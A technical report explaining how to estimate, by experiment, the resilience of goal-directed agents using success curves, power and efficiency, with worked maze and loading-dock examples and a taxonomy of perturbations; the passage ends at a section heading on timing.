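# Estimating the resilience of agents by experiment: how to measure power and efficiency under perturbation

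## What resilience means for an agent with a goal

In the study of robots and other autonomous systems, resilience is the ability to keep succeeding when something goes wrong. The field took the term and most ways of measuring it from ecology and engineering. Those measures suit systems that have a normal condition to return to. An agent with a job to finish may never return to one, so its resilience needs a different definition, and measuring it requires many trial runs in most real cases.

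*Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (Leaf, Adams and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary delivery vehicle that has dropped off its goods and must cross mountains to get home. A boulder blocks the road at the entrance to a narrow canyon, so the vehicle looks for a way off the road. That way climbs steeply, and the vehicle sheds its empty containers to make the climb. A few miles on, it sinks into sand and lets air out of its tires to get a grip. Soft tires handle differently on hard ground, so it also has to change how it steers. If it gets home, it will arrive without its containers, on soft tires, by a route its map did not show. It will have done its job without returning to the state it was in before the boulder.

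### Agents, perturbations and two sorts of goal

In this report, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Its algorithm is the whole decision procedure that turns what it senses into actions, whether programmed or learned. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, a forerunner of the 2023 paper, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz treat a robot as a hardware platform plus an algorithm running on it. This split is useful because the same algorithm can then run on a platform with different sensors. The start state is everything that is true when a run begins. Leaf and colleagues include the agent's memory in it, so two vehicles on the same spot start from different states if one has last year's map and the other has an up-to-date one.

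A perturbation is a change that the experimenter deliberately makes to the agent, its surroundings or its information. Leaf and colleagues describe it more abstractly as altering which courses of events an algorithm can produce, or how likely they are. The boulder fits this description, and so does a helpful change, such as a door opening. The baseline is the same set of trials without the perturbation.

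An agent can complete some goals, while others are ongoing. It meets an achievement goal once it brings about a certain result, such as arriving at an exit. A maintenance goal requires it to keep something within bounds, such as a voltage. The thermostat in Goodrich and colleagues has both kinds of goal, because it must cool a warm room to a chosen temperature within, say, 20 minutes and then keep it there. An experimenter has to decide which of the two goals the trials will test. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) work with the mathematical counterparts of these goals in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*. A reachability objective requires a high enough probability of ever entering a set of goal states, and a safety objective requires a high enough probability of never entering a set of bad states.

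### Measures built for a return to normal

Panerati, Schwind and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the resilience of stochastic dynamic systems under partial observability*, trace the term "resilience" to a 1973 paper by the ecologist C. S. Holling. Holling distinguished resilience from stability, because a resilient ecosystem may settle into a new arrangement instead of returning to the old one. Engineers mostly use the term in the narrower sense of a return to equilibrium, and their best-known measure of it is the resilience triangle.

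On a plot of a system's performance against time, a shock pushes the line down, repair brings it back up, and the dip below the normal level is roughly a triangle. Suppose a water network drops instantly from 100% to 60% of its normal supply and recovers at a steady rate over ten hours. The depth of loss is 40 points, the speed of recovery is 4 points an hour, and the area of the triangle is ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 point-hours of lost supply. A smaller area means greater resilience. As Leaf and colleagues note, the triangle represents the loss and the recovery as roughly straight lines that do not overlap in time, and related measures often assume that performance would have stayed constant without the shock. Depth and speed also need not go together, since a system can resist a shock well and recover from it slowly, but these limitations are acceptable for a water network.

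Research on artificial agents has kept much of this idea. In *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) expect a resilient system under cyberattack to degrade slowly and regain its earlier function fairly fast. Panerati and colleagues call a system resilient if its average cost over every period of a given length stays under a limit. In *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a resilient group of agents must return to optimal actions within a set time after a shock and then keep taking them for a minimum period. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures how the cost of recovery rises with stress, as well as the success rate.

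The triangle is hard to draw for the delivery vehicle because it is not clear what the vertical axis should measure. If it measures whether the vehicle has reached its goal, the line stays at zero until the vehicle arrives and then jumps to one, so the boulder causes no dip. If it measures carrying capacity or tire pressure, the line drops and stays down, which looks like a total lack of resilience even though the vehicle got home. Progress towards home seems a better choice, but the way round a boulder may lead away from home for an hour, and the measure would count the detour as damage.

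Counting recoveries has a similar problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, includes one that divides the number of tasks in which the agent recovered from its initial errors or ambiguities by the total number of multi-step tasks. An agent that handled every obstacle without error would score zero.

None of this is an argument against using the triangle for a voltage controller. Some maintenance goals can also be restated so that an agent either meets or fails them. Leaf and colleagues observe that "operate as long as possible" has no point of success. Changing it to "operate for at least T hours" gives it one.

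### Competence, and resilience to something

The alternative is to ask only whether the agent reaches its goal, how probably, and how soon. Leaf and colleagues begin with competence. An algorithm X is competent from start state s₀ if

$$P(\text{goal reached by time } t \mid s_0;\, X) \;\ge\; \theta,$$

where θ is the threshold, the success probability that counts as good enough. The deadline t is there because a goal is usually not worth pursuing forever, and θ because hardly any real agent succeeds every time. Resilience to a perturbation δ is the same condition with the perturbation in place:

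$$P(\text{goal reached by time } t \mid s_0, \delta;\, X) \;\ge\; \theta.$$

No earlier level of performance appears in either line, so the vehicle may shed whatever it likes on the way.

This definition can conflict with everyday use of the word. With θ = 0.9, an agent that falls from 97% success to 91% under a perturbation is resilient to it, but an agent that succeeds 60% of the time with or without the perturbation is not. Many people would call the second agent resilient too. Leaf and colleagues themselves use the word in nearly this sense when they describe two algorithms for robot groups as resilient to the loss of robots because the loss barely changed the results, although one of the two seldom succeeded on the hard tasks to begin with. Reporting the baseline next to the perturbed result lets readers tell which sense of resilience applies.

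The formula also shows that a statement such as "this robot is resilient" is incomplete without a perturbation, goal, start state, deadline and threshold. The definition of Leaf and colleagues is general, but each number calculated from it applies only to one choice of these inputs. For example, a robot that replans around newly discovered obstacles may still fail when its sensors become noisy, because it can no longer tell where the obstacles are. A technical report from MITRE, an American research organisation, similarly states that any resilience metric must specify its set of events, the boundaries of the system and the timeframe. *Toward Metrics for Cyber Resilience* goes further and argues that a general set of numerical metrics for cyber systems is impractical because resilience depends heavily on context.

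### The success curve

Competence and resilience are both yes-or-no verdicts at a single deadline. More useful is the whole success curve p(t), the probability that the agent has reached its goal by time t. Here is a made-up example. A robot carries parts to a loading dock, and each trial may last up to 60 minutes. In ten baseline trials it arrives after 12, 13, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 18 and 21 minutes, and once it does not arrive at all. In ten more trials the experimenter closes the main corridor. The robot now arrives after 14, 19, 24, 26, 31, 33, 38 and 47 minutes and fails twice. Counting the arrivals up to each moment and dividing by ten gives two estimated curves:

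| Minutes elapsed | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Corridor closed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With θ = 0.8 and a deadline of 60 minutes, the robot passes as resilient to the closed corridor. It fails with a 30-minute deadline, when its estimated probability of arriving is only 0.4. It also fails with the 60-minute deadline if θ is raised to 0.9, though it remains competent in the baseline. These verdicts are illustrations, since ten trials give only rough estimates of the true probabilities. A curve of this kind never falls, because a robot that has arrived by one deadline has also arrived by any later one. The curve also counts trials in which the robot never arrived. An average arrival time would have to leave them out, so an algorithm that often gave up could look fast. Leaf and colleagues compare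 algorithms using two numbers taken from this curve. Power is its height at a given deadline, and efficiency reflects how early it reaches the threshold.

### Listing, proving and sampling

The true curve is a fact about the agent and its world. We can learn about it in three ways: by listing every possible course of events, by proving something about it from assumptions, or by running trials and counting outcomes.

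When there are few possibilities, they can all be listed. In one case study, Leaf and colleagues put a simulated robot in a small grid maze where two roadblocks may appear and one door may open. Both algorithms they test are deterministic, so each algorithm takes exactly one path for each combination of roadblocks and door, and the researchers can follow every path to its end. For each combination, the success curve is either a single step from zero to one or a flat line at zero.

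A proof can cover infinitely many worlds at once, provided they all satisfy its assumptions. Leaf and colleagues assume a world that the agent sees completely, in which each action has one certain result and nothing can undo the goal. They compare an algorithm that always takes the shortest path with one that usually does so but otherwise picks another action at random. Without disturbance, the shortest-path algorithm is at least as likely to have reached the goal at every moment. But it has exactly one move for each state, so if a move it relies on is deleted, there is at least one state from which it can no longer reach the goal, however long it tries. The randomising algorithm will eventually try another move and, apart from some degenerate cases, keeps a positive chance of reaching the goal. The theorem shows which algorithm does better after the deletion but not by how much, since that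 chance could be as small as one in a million.

Proving resilience to repeated disruption quickly becomes hard. *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience* (Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues, 2024) considers a researcher flying from Frankfurt to a conference in Dubrovnik, when flights may be cancelled or diverted and the conference itself may move. A travel plan withstands one disruption if, for every possible disruption, there is a new plan that still gets the researcher there on time. Each further disruption adds another "for every" and another "there is". The paper proves that, even for a restricted class of systems, the resilience problem with n disruptions is complete for level 2n+1 of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that computer scientists believe get harder at each level.

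Between the small maze and the systems that defeat exact methods lies a middle case, the Markov chain. This is a model with a finite set of states in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. If a model gives the chances for every action, and the agent's algorithm fixes how it chooses actions, the two together form such a chain. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) sets out the calculation: write the probabilities of being in each state as a vector **p**, write the chances of moving between states as a matrix P, and multiply,

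$$\boldsymbol{p}_{k+1} = P\,\boldsymbol{p}_k .$$

If the agent stays in the goal state once it gets there, the goal's entry in the vector after k steps is the value of the success curve at k. Suppose a travelling vehicle has a 0.6 chance each hour of getting home, a 0.1 chance of getting stuck for good and a 0.3 chance of still being on its way. Its success curve is 0.6, 0.78 and 0.834 after the first three hours and levels off near 0.857. If a perturbation halves the hourly chance of getting home to 0.3 and raises the chance of still being on its way to 0.6, the curve becomes 0.3, 0.48 and 0.588 and levels off at 0.75. With θ = 0.8, the unperturbed vehicle is competent from the third hour, but no amount of extra time would make it resilient to the perturbation.

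Software does this for much larger chains. The model checker Storm, used in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), takes a model, a policy (the rule for choosing actions) and a property, and returns a figure such as a 0.82 probability of reaching the goal. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) computes whole curves. For example, the highest possible probability that a robot passes from a safe state to an unsafe one levels off at about 0.37 after 42 steps in one scenario and at about 0.69 after 76 in another. Panerati and colleagues extend exact calculation to systems observed only through imperfect sensors, with computing time that grows in proportion to the length of the run. All these methods need the transition probabilities. Grover and colleagues state that their method assumes somebody has the model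 or can learn it from data. If the model is learned, the arithmetic is still exact, but its inputs are estimates.

In large systems, the number of states becomes an obstacle. One robot on a grid of 17 by 17 cells has 289 possible positions. Ten robots on the same grid have 289¹⁰ joint positions, about 4 × 10²⁴, not counting what each robot has in memory. Learned algorithms are harder still, because nobody wrote down the rule that the network follows. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that checking such a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, so researchers have turned to probabilistic estimates. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for networks with memory, methods that extract a finite model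 scale exponentially with the size of the network's internal state.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) calculates probabilities, one input at a time, for networks that generate their output step by step, such as language models. The method prunes unlikely continuations and bounds the resulting error. But it needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and it covers only what the model generates. An agent in a warehouse or on the web also depends on surroundings for which no one has a table of probabilities.

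Sampling requires much less. The experimenter must be able to put the agent in its start state, impose the perturbation and recognise success, but doesn't need to know what happens in between. Goodrich and colleagues used this method with 50 runs of a robot crossing a 17-by-17 grid, in a hard condition where it moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time. They knew every transition probability in that grid and could have calculated the curve exactly. That calculation isn't possible for a group of several hundred robots, which Leaf and colleagues study in simulation. Errors in the simulator do affect the results of simulated trials, and Ligo and colleagues warn that a simulation accounts only for the threats its makers already know about. Leaf and colleagues regard exact measurement as practical only in small, well-defined domains. They don't consider this much of a loss, because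 a designer choosing between two algorithms mostly needs to know which is more resilient, and estimates are often enough to determine that.

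## Power and efficiency, worked out in a small maze

The experimenter measures power by picking a time and reading the probability off the success curve, and efficiency by picking a probability and reading off the time. Leaf and colleagues define both for a single start state and a single perturbation, and leave multiple start states to future work.

### Two readings of one curve

Power at a deadline t is the highest point of the success curve p up to that moment:

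$$\text{power}(t) = \max_{0 \le \tau \le t} p(\tau).$$

If the curve counts arrivals, it never falls, so power is p(t). Taking the maximum matters only when a goal can be undone after it is reached. Suppose a robot stacks a box that may later topple, and p(t) is the chance that the box is standing at minute t. If p(10) is 0.9 and p(20) is 0.7, power at the 20-minute deadline is still 0.9, which would mislead a customer who arrives at minute 20.

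"Power" here does not mean statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. It also does not mean influence over the world, as it does in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which uses the word for the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Efficiency starts from t_sat, the first time at which the curve reaches the threshold θ. If the curve never gets there within the time limit, Leaf and colleagues set t_sat equal to Tmax. Then

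$$\text{efficiency}(\theta) = \frac{T_{\max} - t_{\text{sat}}}{T_{\max}}.$$

In the loading-dock example, with a limit of 60 minutes and θ = 0.8, the eighth arrival in ten baseline trials comes at minute 18, so efficiency is 42/60 = 0.70. With the corridor closed, the eighth arrival comes at minute 47, and efficiency drops to 13/60, about 0.22. Power at 60 minutes drops only from 0.9 to 0.8, so closing the corridor mainly slows the robot down.

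The two numbers give the same pass or fail result because, for any deadline before Tmax, power reaches θ if and only if t_sat falls on or before the deadline. The notation differs in the earlier paper by Leaf and Adams (2022), *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*, where θ stands for power itself.

People who benchmark optimisation software read their curves in the same two ways. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, call a reading at a fixed time "fixed-budget" and a reading at a fixed quality "fixed-target". They prefer fixed targets because "half the error" often has no clear meaning, unlike "twice as fast". That objection is weaker for power, which is measured as a probability, so a robot at 0.8 succeeds twice as often as a robot at 0.4.

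Efficiency depends on the time limit, which is a good reason not to quote ratios of efficiencies. The baseline efficiency of 0.70 is about three times the 0.22 measured with the corridor closed, but closing the corridor makes the robot take 2.6 times as long (47 minutes against 18). With a time limit of 120 minutes, the same arrival times would give efficiencies of 0.85 and 0.61. Printing t_sat next to the efficiency avoids the problem.

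An efficiency of zero is also ambiguous, because an algorithm scores zero whether it reaches the threshold at the last moment or never comes near it. Leaf and colleagues point out that a short time limit can leave two algorithms tied at zero when a longer limit would separate them. When a run misses its target, Hansen and colleagues treat the length of the run as a lower bound on the unknown time needed, and suggest running the program for longer.

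Both measures also leave out any effort that does not cause delay. In *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, two methods for household robots succeed on 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks but differ 4.8-fold in recovery cost, an index that combines extra planning, extra movement and added risk. The two methods would have nearly equal power, and their efficiency would reflect the difference in recovery cost only where it made one of them finish later.

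### When one curve is never lower

Algorithm m dominates algorithm n if

$$p_m(t) \ge p_n(t) \quad \text{for every } t \le T_{\max}.$$

Two identical curves dominate each other under this definition, so Leaf and colleagues call it weak dominance. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013), which studies search programs that make random choices, adds the requirement that the dominating curve be strictly higher at some moment.

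If m dominates n, it has at least as much power at every deadline and reaches every threshold no later. Doerr (2018), in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*, sets out a further consequence. However one prices time, as long as later is never cheaper, the faster algorithm's expected cost is no higher. (In Doerr's wording it is the longer running time that "dominates", so the word points the other way.)

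Comparing averages gives no such guarantee. Say one robot takes 2 minutes on half its runs and 16 minutes on the other half, while another always takes 10. The first has the lower mean, 9 minutes. But if the penalty for a run is the square of its length in minutes, the first robot's average penalty is (4 + 256)/2 = 130 and the second's is 100.

Neither of these robots dominates the other, because the first is ahead until minute 10 and the second is ahead from then until minute 16. Dominance requires the same robot to be ahead at every moment, so it cannot order pairs whose curves cross. Power and efficiency each reduce a curve to a single number, so either measure can order every pair, allowing for ties.

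The ranking depends on the number of steps at which the curves are compared. Hoos and Stützle plot two search programs whose curves cross at about 420 steps. One program is ahead before that point but levels off near a success probability of 0.08, while the other keeps improving. A benchmark that stopped at 300 steps would therefore rank the two programs differently from one that stopped at 1,000.

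### Two ways out of a maze

Leaf and colleagues apply these ideas to the small grid maze from the previous section. The robot moves one square per time step and has to leave by either of two exits. Of the two possible roadblocks, one cuts the direct route to Exit 1 and the other closes Exit 2. The door opens onto a new route. The robot's memory includes a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, which holds at most ten entries.

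The first algorithm is a planner, which searches a map for a route before the robot moves. Each move in the route it is trying takes up one slot of the stack, and the planner abandons that route when the stack is full. If the robot meets a wall that is not on the map, the planner searches again, but the moves already made stay on the stack and leave less room for new ones.

The planner uses depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another and ordinarily accepts the first route it finds. Leaf and colleagues describe its routes as the shortest possible, but their published pseudocode has no step that compares routes, so anyone rerunning the study will have to add one.

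The second algorithm, an explorer, uses a version of Trémaux's algorithm, a nineteenth-century method for getting out of a maze without a map. The robot follows each corridor and turns back at dead ends. When it reaches a new junction, it puts it on the stack and takes the first untried branch in the order west, north, south, east. When it has tried every branch, it removes the junction from the stack and leaves by the way it first came in. Only junctions take up slots, and no path in this maze has more than ten junctions, so the explorer can reach every square.

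Two roadblocks and a door give eight combinations. If both roadblocks are there and the door stays shut, no algorithm can get out, and Leaf and colleagues set that case aside. Keeping it would have pulled the worst case of every possible algorithm down to zero. Seven conditions remain, including the undisturbed maze:

| Route to Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Door | Explorer's steps | Planner gets out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
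| open | open | shut | 10 | yes |
| open | open | open | 10 | yes |
| blocked | open | shut | 10 | yes, after turning back |
| blocked | open | open | 10 | yes, after turning back |
| open | blocked | shut | 25 | yes |
| open | blocked | open | 25 | yes |
| blocked | blocked | open | 31 | no |

The explorer tries west first, which leads to Exit 2, so a roadblock at Exit 1 affects it only if Exit 2 is also blocked. Leaf and colleagues chose that order of directions to contrast the explorer with the planner, which heads for Exit 1. The step counts therefore illustrate the metrics but are weak evidence of how explorers and planners compare in general.

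### The worst case

To get a worst case, Leaf and colleagues take the lowest efficiency, or the lowest power, over the set of conditions. Here they know every outcome, so the minimum is exact; estimating one from samples is harder, and a later section deals with it. They set Tmax to 49, the length of a path that touches every square. The explorer's slowest condition takes 31 steps, so its worst-case efficiency is

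$$\frac{49 - 31}{49} = \frac{18}{49} \approx 37\%.$$

This holds for every threshold above zero, because the explorer's curve in each condition jumps straight from zero to one. The planner's worst-case efficiency is zero because it fails one of the seven conditions. The explorer's 37% depends partly on the time limit. With Tmax = 31 it would also be zero, even though the explorer would still get out of every maze in time.

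The planner's worst-case power is zero at every deadline. The explorer's is zero up to step 30 and one from step 31. The sentence in the paper that reports these results attributes both to the planner, but the second can only refer to the explorer.

### Two meanings of average efficiency

For the average case, Leaf and colleagues average the seven curves, assuming that the seven conditions are equally likely. The explorer's averaged curve is 0 until step 10, then 4/7 (0.57), then 6/7 (0.86) from step 25, and 1 from step 31. The planner's averaged curve cannot rise above 6/7.

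That ceiling explains their main comparison. They report that the planner is more efficient for thresholds below about 0.85 and the explorer is more efficient above that. The exact crossover is 6/7, or about 0.857. The planner reaches any threshold up to 6/7 sooner than the explorer, so it must get to Exit 1 in fewer than ten steps and complete its detour to Exit 2 in fewer than 25. It never reaches a threshold above 6/7.

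So a designer who requires 85% success should prefer the planner, and one who requires 86% should prefer the explorer. The point where the preference switches depends on the assumed odds. If the one condition that defeats the planner had a probability of 1% instead of one in seven, the planner's curve would rise to 0.99, and the switch would move to 0.99 too.

Power shows a similar reversal over time. Leaf and colleagues write that the planner is more powerful up to t = 31, but from step 25 to step 30 the explorer has also reached 6/7, so the planner can at best tie during those steps.

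The second trap in the paper lies in the words "average efficiency". The formal definition says to work out the efficiency in each condition and then take the mean. For the explorer that gives

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(4\cdot\frac{39}{49} + 2\cdot\frac{24}{49} + \frac{18}{49}\right) = \frac{222}{343} \approx 0.65,$$

whatever θ is. But when Leaf and colleagues compare the two algorithms, they read efficiency off the averaged curve, and there θ matters a great deal:

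| Threshold | Explorer's efficiency on the averaged curve |
|---|---|
| up to 4/7 | 39/49 ≈ 0.80 |
| above 4/7, up to 6/7 | 24/49 ≈ 0.49 |
| above 6/7 | 18/49 ≈ 0.37 |

The difference affects the ranking. Under the formal definition, the planner's average doesn't depend on θ either, so the ranking is the same at every threshold and doesn't switch at 0.85. A few more steps in the planner's detour can change which algorithm is ahead. If the planner needed 8 steps to reach Exit 1 and 18 for its detour, its mean efficiency would be 226/343, just above the explorer's. With a detour of 22 steps, it would be 218/343, just below the explorer's.

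Average power has no such double meaning in this maze, because the mean of the seven heights at a fixed time is the height of the mean curve at that time. Worst-case efficiency has none either, because the lowest of the seven curves reaches θ when the slowest condition does. Only average efficiency is ambiguous, because efficiency depends on when a curve reaches θ, and the mean curve generally does not reach θ at the average of the seven separate times.

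The two are still exactly related, because 0.65 is the mean of the three values in the table, weighted by the range of thresholds each covers (4/7, 2/7 and 1/7). It also equals the area under the averaged curve divided by Tmax. In this maze, the formal definition therefore amounts to averaging over every possible threshold, which is odd if the designer has a particular one in mind.

The efficiency of the averaged curve suits someone who has to promise that a robot will be out by a certain time without knowing which roadblocks it will meet. Someone who sends out many robots and cares about the total time saved is better served by the mean of the separate efficiencies. Either is reasonable to report, as long as the report says which one it is.

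In any one maze, the explorer's chance of success by step 10 is either zero or one. The averaged curve's value of 0.57 at that step comes entirely from not knowing which maze the robot will face. The averaged curves cross for the same reason. In a single maze, each algorithm's curve jumps once from zero to one, so the curve of whichever algorithm gets out first is never below the other.

Hoos and Stützle found a subtler version of the problem when they ran a search program on 100 random logic puzzles. The shape of the curve for a single puzzle implies that it makes no difference when the program is restarted. But the average of the 100 curves suggests a best restart time of about 750 steps. Restarting at that point would favour the easy puzzles at the expense of the hard ones.

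### Fixed routes and random ones

One maze with a hand-picked order of turns is weak evidence for a general trade-off between speed and resilience. Leaf and colleagues support the trade-off with two theorems about the two algorithms that the previous section compared in a fully visible, predictable world. The first, here called the fixed route-follower, always takes the shortest path. The second, the randomised route-follower, sometimes picks another move at random.

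The first theorem is that the fixed route-follower dominates from every start state when nothing is perturbed. To prove it, let T* be the number of steps on the shortest route. Before T*, both curves are zero because no agent can arrive in fewer than T* steps. From T* on, the fixed route-follower's curve is one, the maximum for a probability.

The maze has two rooms, each with its own exit, and a door between them. The fixed route-follower leaves by the exit of whichever room it is in, so it is out after one step. At each step, the randomised one uses that exit with probability 0.9 and goes to the other room with probability 0.1. Its probability of being out is 0.9 after one step, 0.99 after two and 0.999 after three, always slightly below the fixed route-follower's probability of 1.

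The second theorem covers the case where both algorithms lose one move that the fixed route-follower relies on. Then, for some start state, deadline, time limit and threshold, the randomised route-follower does at least as well as the fixed one in both worst-case power and worst-case efficiency. In the proof, the algorithms start from the state where the move was removed. The fixed route-follower can never succeed from there, so its power and efficiency are zero. The randomised one's success probability becomes positive at some time, and its efficiency is also positive if the threshold is no higher than that probability and the time limit is later than that time.

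If the exit of the first room is jammed and pushing at it uses up a step, a fixed route-follower that starts there pushes forever. The randomised agent has a 0.09 chance of being out after two steps and a 0.57 chance after ten, and the chance reaches 0.9 after 26 steps. With a limit of 20 steps and θ = 0.5, the randomised agent's efficiency is 0.55 and the fixed one's is zero, as the theorem implies. With the same limit and θ = 0.9, both efficiencies are zero.

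The start state matters just as much. From the second room, whose exit still works, the fixed route-follower gets out in one step every time and still dominates the randomised one. The theorem guarantees only that at least one bad start exists, not how many there are or how often a robot would begin in one.

The printed wording is weaker still, because "at least as well" allows ties, and at a deadline of zero any two algorithms that have not yet reached the goal are tied. The proof establishes a strict advantage, but only by assuming that every other state is a single move away from the one that was cut off, which is false of almost any maze. It would be enough to assume that some route to a goal remains. Without the door between the two rooms, the randomised route-follower would also be stuck behind the jammed exit.

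The bigger limitation is that the randomised agent is compared with a fixed route-follower, which works from a table it cannot change. An agent that noticed the jam and replanned would lose one step on the failed push, then walk through the door and always leave by the other exit on step three. With a 20-step limit, its efficiency would be 0.85 at every threshold, far better than the randomised agent's. The theorem counts against agents that cannot replan, so it does not count against the planner in the maze.

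Duan, Baharisangari and colleagues, in *On a Notion of Resilience for Markov Decision Processes*, prove stronger results, about worlds instead of particular algorithms. They define the resilience degree of a world as the smallest number of actions that must be removed before the target is no longer reachable with probability one. The degree is two from the first of the two rooms, because jamming the exit is not enough unless the inner door is blocked too. A degree of two guarantees that a good enough strategy remains after the loss of any single action, which the second theorem does not attempt to show. They also show that computing the degree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

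## Choosing the perturbations

Only three things could change in the small maze, so Leaf and colleagues could test every combination of them. A robot in a real warehouse can meet more disturbances than anyone could list, so the experimenter has to choose a few, and the measured power and efficiency will hold only for those.

### Five kinds of change

Leaf and colleagues sort perturbations by how they change the courses of events an agent can bring about. An ablation removes some of them, for example by breaking the robot's arm or blocking a road. An addition creates new ones, such as when a door opens or the robot gets another sensor. A distortion leaves the same events possible but changes their odds, for example when wheels slip more often. A shift combines several of these changes, such as a flood that closes one corridor and makes the others slippery. A transformation changes the goal,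 for example when a manager sends the robot to a different dock.

Additions and distortions can be hard to tell apart. Leaf and colleagues count the repair of a broken effector (an arm, a wheel or anything else an agent acts with) as an addition, but count a malfunctioning effector that begins to work as a distortion. The difference seems to be whether the part worked at all before. Repairing a gripper that never closed gives the robot a new action, while repairing one that closed half the time only makes it more reliable. We also can't tell from the kind of change whether it will hurt the agent, since a newly opened door can lead a robot to take a longer route.

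Leaf and colleagues leave transformations out of their study. A success curve counts arrivals at one goal, so the experimenter has to decide what to count after a switch. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) offers a workable design, using agents trained to play many simulated games. Across 500 tasks, the researchers extended each episode to 1.5 times its usual length, switched the goal after the first third, and scored only the rest, which was as long as a normal episode. For comparison, they ran the same agent with its memory wiped at the switch. The scores were almost identical, so any memory of the old goal did the agent little harm.

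### Where the change acts

A perturbation can act on what the agent senses, on what it can do, on its surroundings or on its computation. Here are some possibilities for the loading-dock robot:

| Acts on | Ablation | Addition | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | a camera fails | the robot gets a second camera | the picture becomes grainy |
| Action | the robot can no longer reverse | a dead lifting arm works again | the wheels slip more often |
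| Surroundings | a corridor closes | a locked door opens | a corridor is crowded more often |
| Computation | half the memory is gone | the robot gets more memory | the planner runs out of time more often |

The effect of noise depends on where it enters, so "noise" alone is a poor description of a test. A robot with noisy motors can detect that it has drifted and steer back, but a robot with a noisy position sensor may steer away from a course that was fine. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks, has separate modules for disturbing observations, actions and surroundings, which an experimenter can use alone or together. For language-model agents, *AgentPerturb* (2026) likewise crosses four targets with three types of corruption.

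An agent may cope well with one kind of perturbation and badly with another. The eight phone-operating agents in *AndroidReality* (2026) all had success rates that fell by between 13 and 36 percentage points under perturbation. They handled delayed or dropped taps fairly well, because they tried the same action again. But even after dismissing an interruption, an agent sometimes failed to finish a task that it had completed on an undisturbed run, apparently because it had lost track of what it was doing.

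### How severe, and on what scale

*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) tests 21 simulated agents under eight conditions: noise of 1%, 3% or 4% on their actions, noise of 1% or 3% on their observations, a push of 5 or 10 newtons, and gravity raised to 110%. A push of 10 newtons is clearly more severe than one of 5, but comparing its severity with that of 3% noise requires a common scale. Without one, agents may seem more resilient to pushes than to noise only because the experimenter chose gentle pushes.

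*Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022) discusses two candidates for such a scale. One counts the elementary changes needed to turn the original world into the perturbed one, where an elementary change affects a single action in a single state, or the start state. This count is simple but crude. Moving a taxi passenger's destination counts as two changes, and blocking any road counts as one. Keren and colleagues point out that changing a single reward from positive to negative can completely alter how an agent should behave.

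The other candidate, which they take from earlier work by Song and colleagues, pairs each state s of the original world with its counterpart s′ in the perturbed one and calculates

$$d(s,s') = \max_{a}\big\{\,|r(s,a)-r'(s',a)| + c\,T(P_{s,a},\,P'_{s',a})\,\big\}.$$

Here r is the reward for action a, P gives the probabilities of the next state, T measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. The size of the perturbation is the sum of d over all pairs of states.

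Keren and colleagues generated random changes up to sizes of 50, 150 and 200 in three simulated games. In one of them, Cleanup, agents have to clean a river so that apples will grow. Groups that did not communicate kept 62%, 21% and 6% of their original reward at the three sizes, so the scale ranked the perturbations sensibly within that game. But the same size did different amounts of damage in different games. At size 200, groups that did not communicate kept 6% of their reward in Cleanup and 27% in a taxi game. The sum also includes states that the agent never visits, so a wall in an unused corner can count as much as one across the main route. Calculating it requires the rewards and transition probabilities of the whole world, which most people who resort to trials don't have.

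Grover and colleagues measure a disturbance by how many of the agent's decisions it overrides. The breaking point is the smallest number of overrides that pushes the agent's success probability below the required level. In one of their examples, the breaking point is 2 in the worst case but only 1.1 on average. One override is never enough to push success below that level, but an adversary who occasionally adds a second can do so. This unit allows a gust of wind to be compared with a motor fault, but it counts every override the same and does not directly describe a grainy camera or lost memory.

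There is no good general-purpose measure of severity across kinds of perturbation yet. Where operating records exist, rarity is a practical substitute. For example, if one run in a hundred includes a push of at least 10 newtons, and one in a hundred includes sensor noise of at least 3%, then a 10-newton push and 3% noise can count as equally severe. Without records, it is safer to measure each kind of perturbation on its own physical scale and compare algorithms only within a kind.

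Grades such as "easy" and "hard" are a weak replacement for a physical scale, as a test with the board game Monopoly illustrates. The test was part of SAIL-ON, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA on AI systems that meet novel situations. Its simulator can change an attribute (such as the colour of a property), introduce a new class of object, or change the representation, for example by scrambling the layout of the board (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025, *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*). *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's results for one agent, which won 76% of its games without any change.

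| Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| New class | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| Representation | 75% | 78% | 82% |

The agent's results got steadily worse with the grade only for new classes of object. With changes of representation they got steadily better.

### When it starts and how long it lasts

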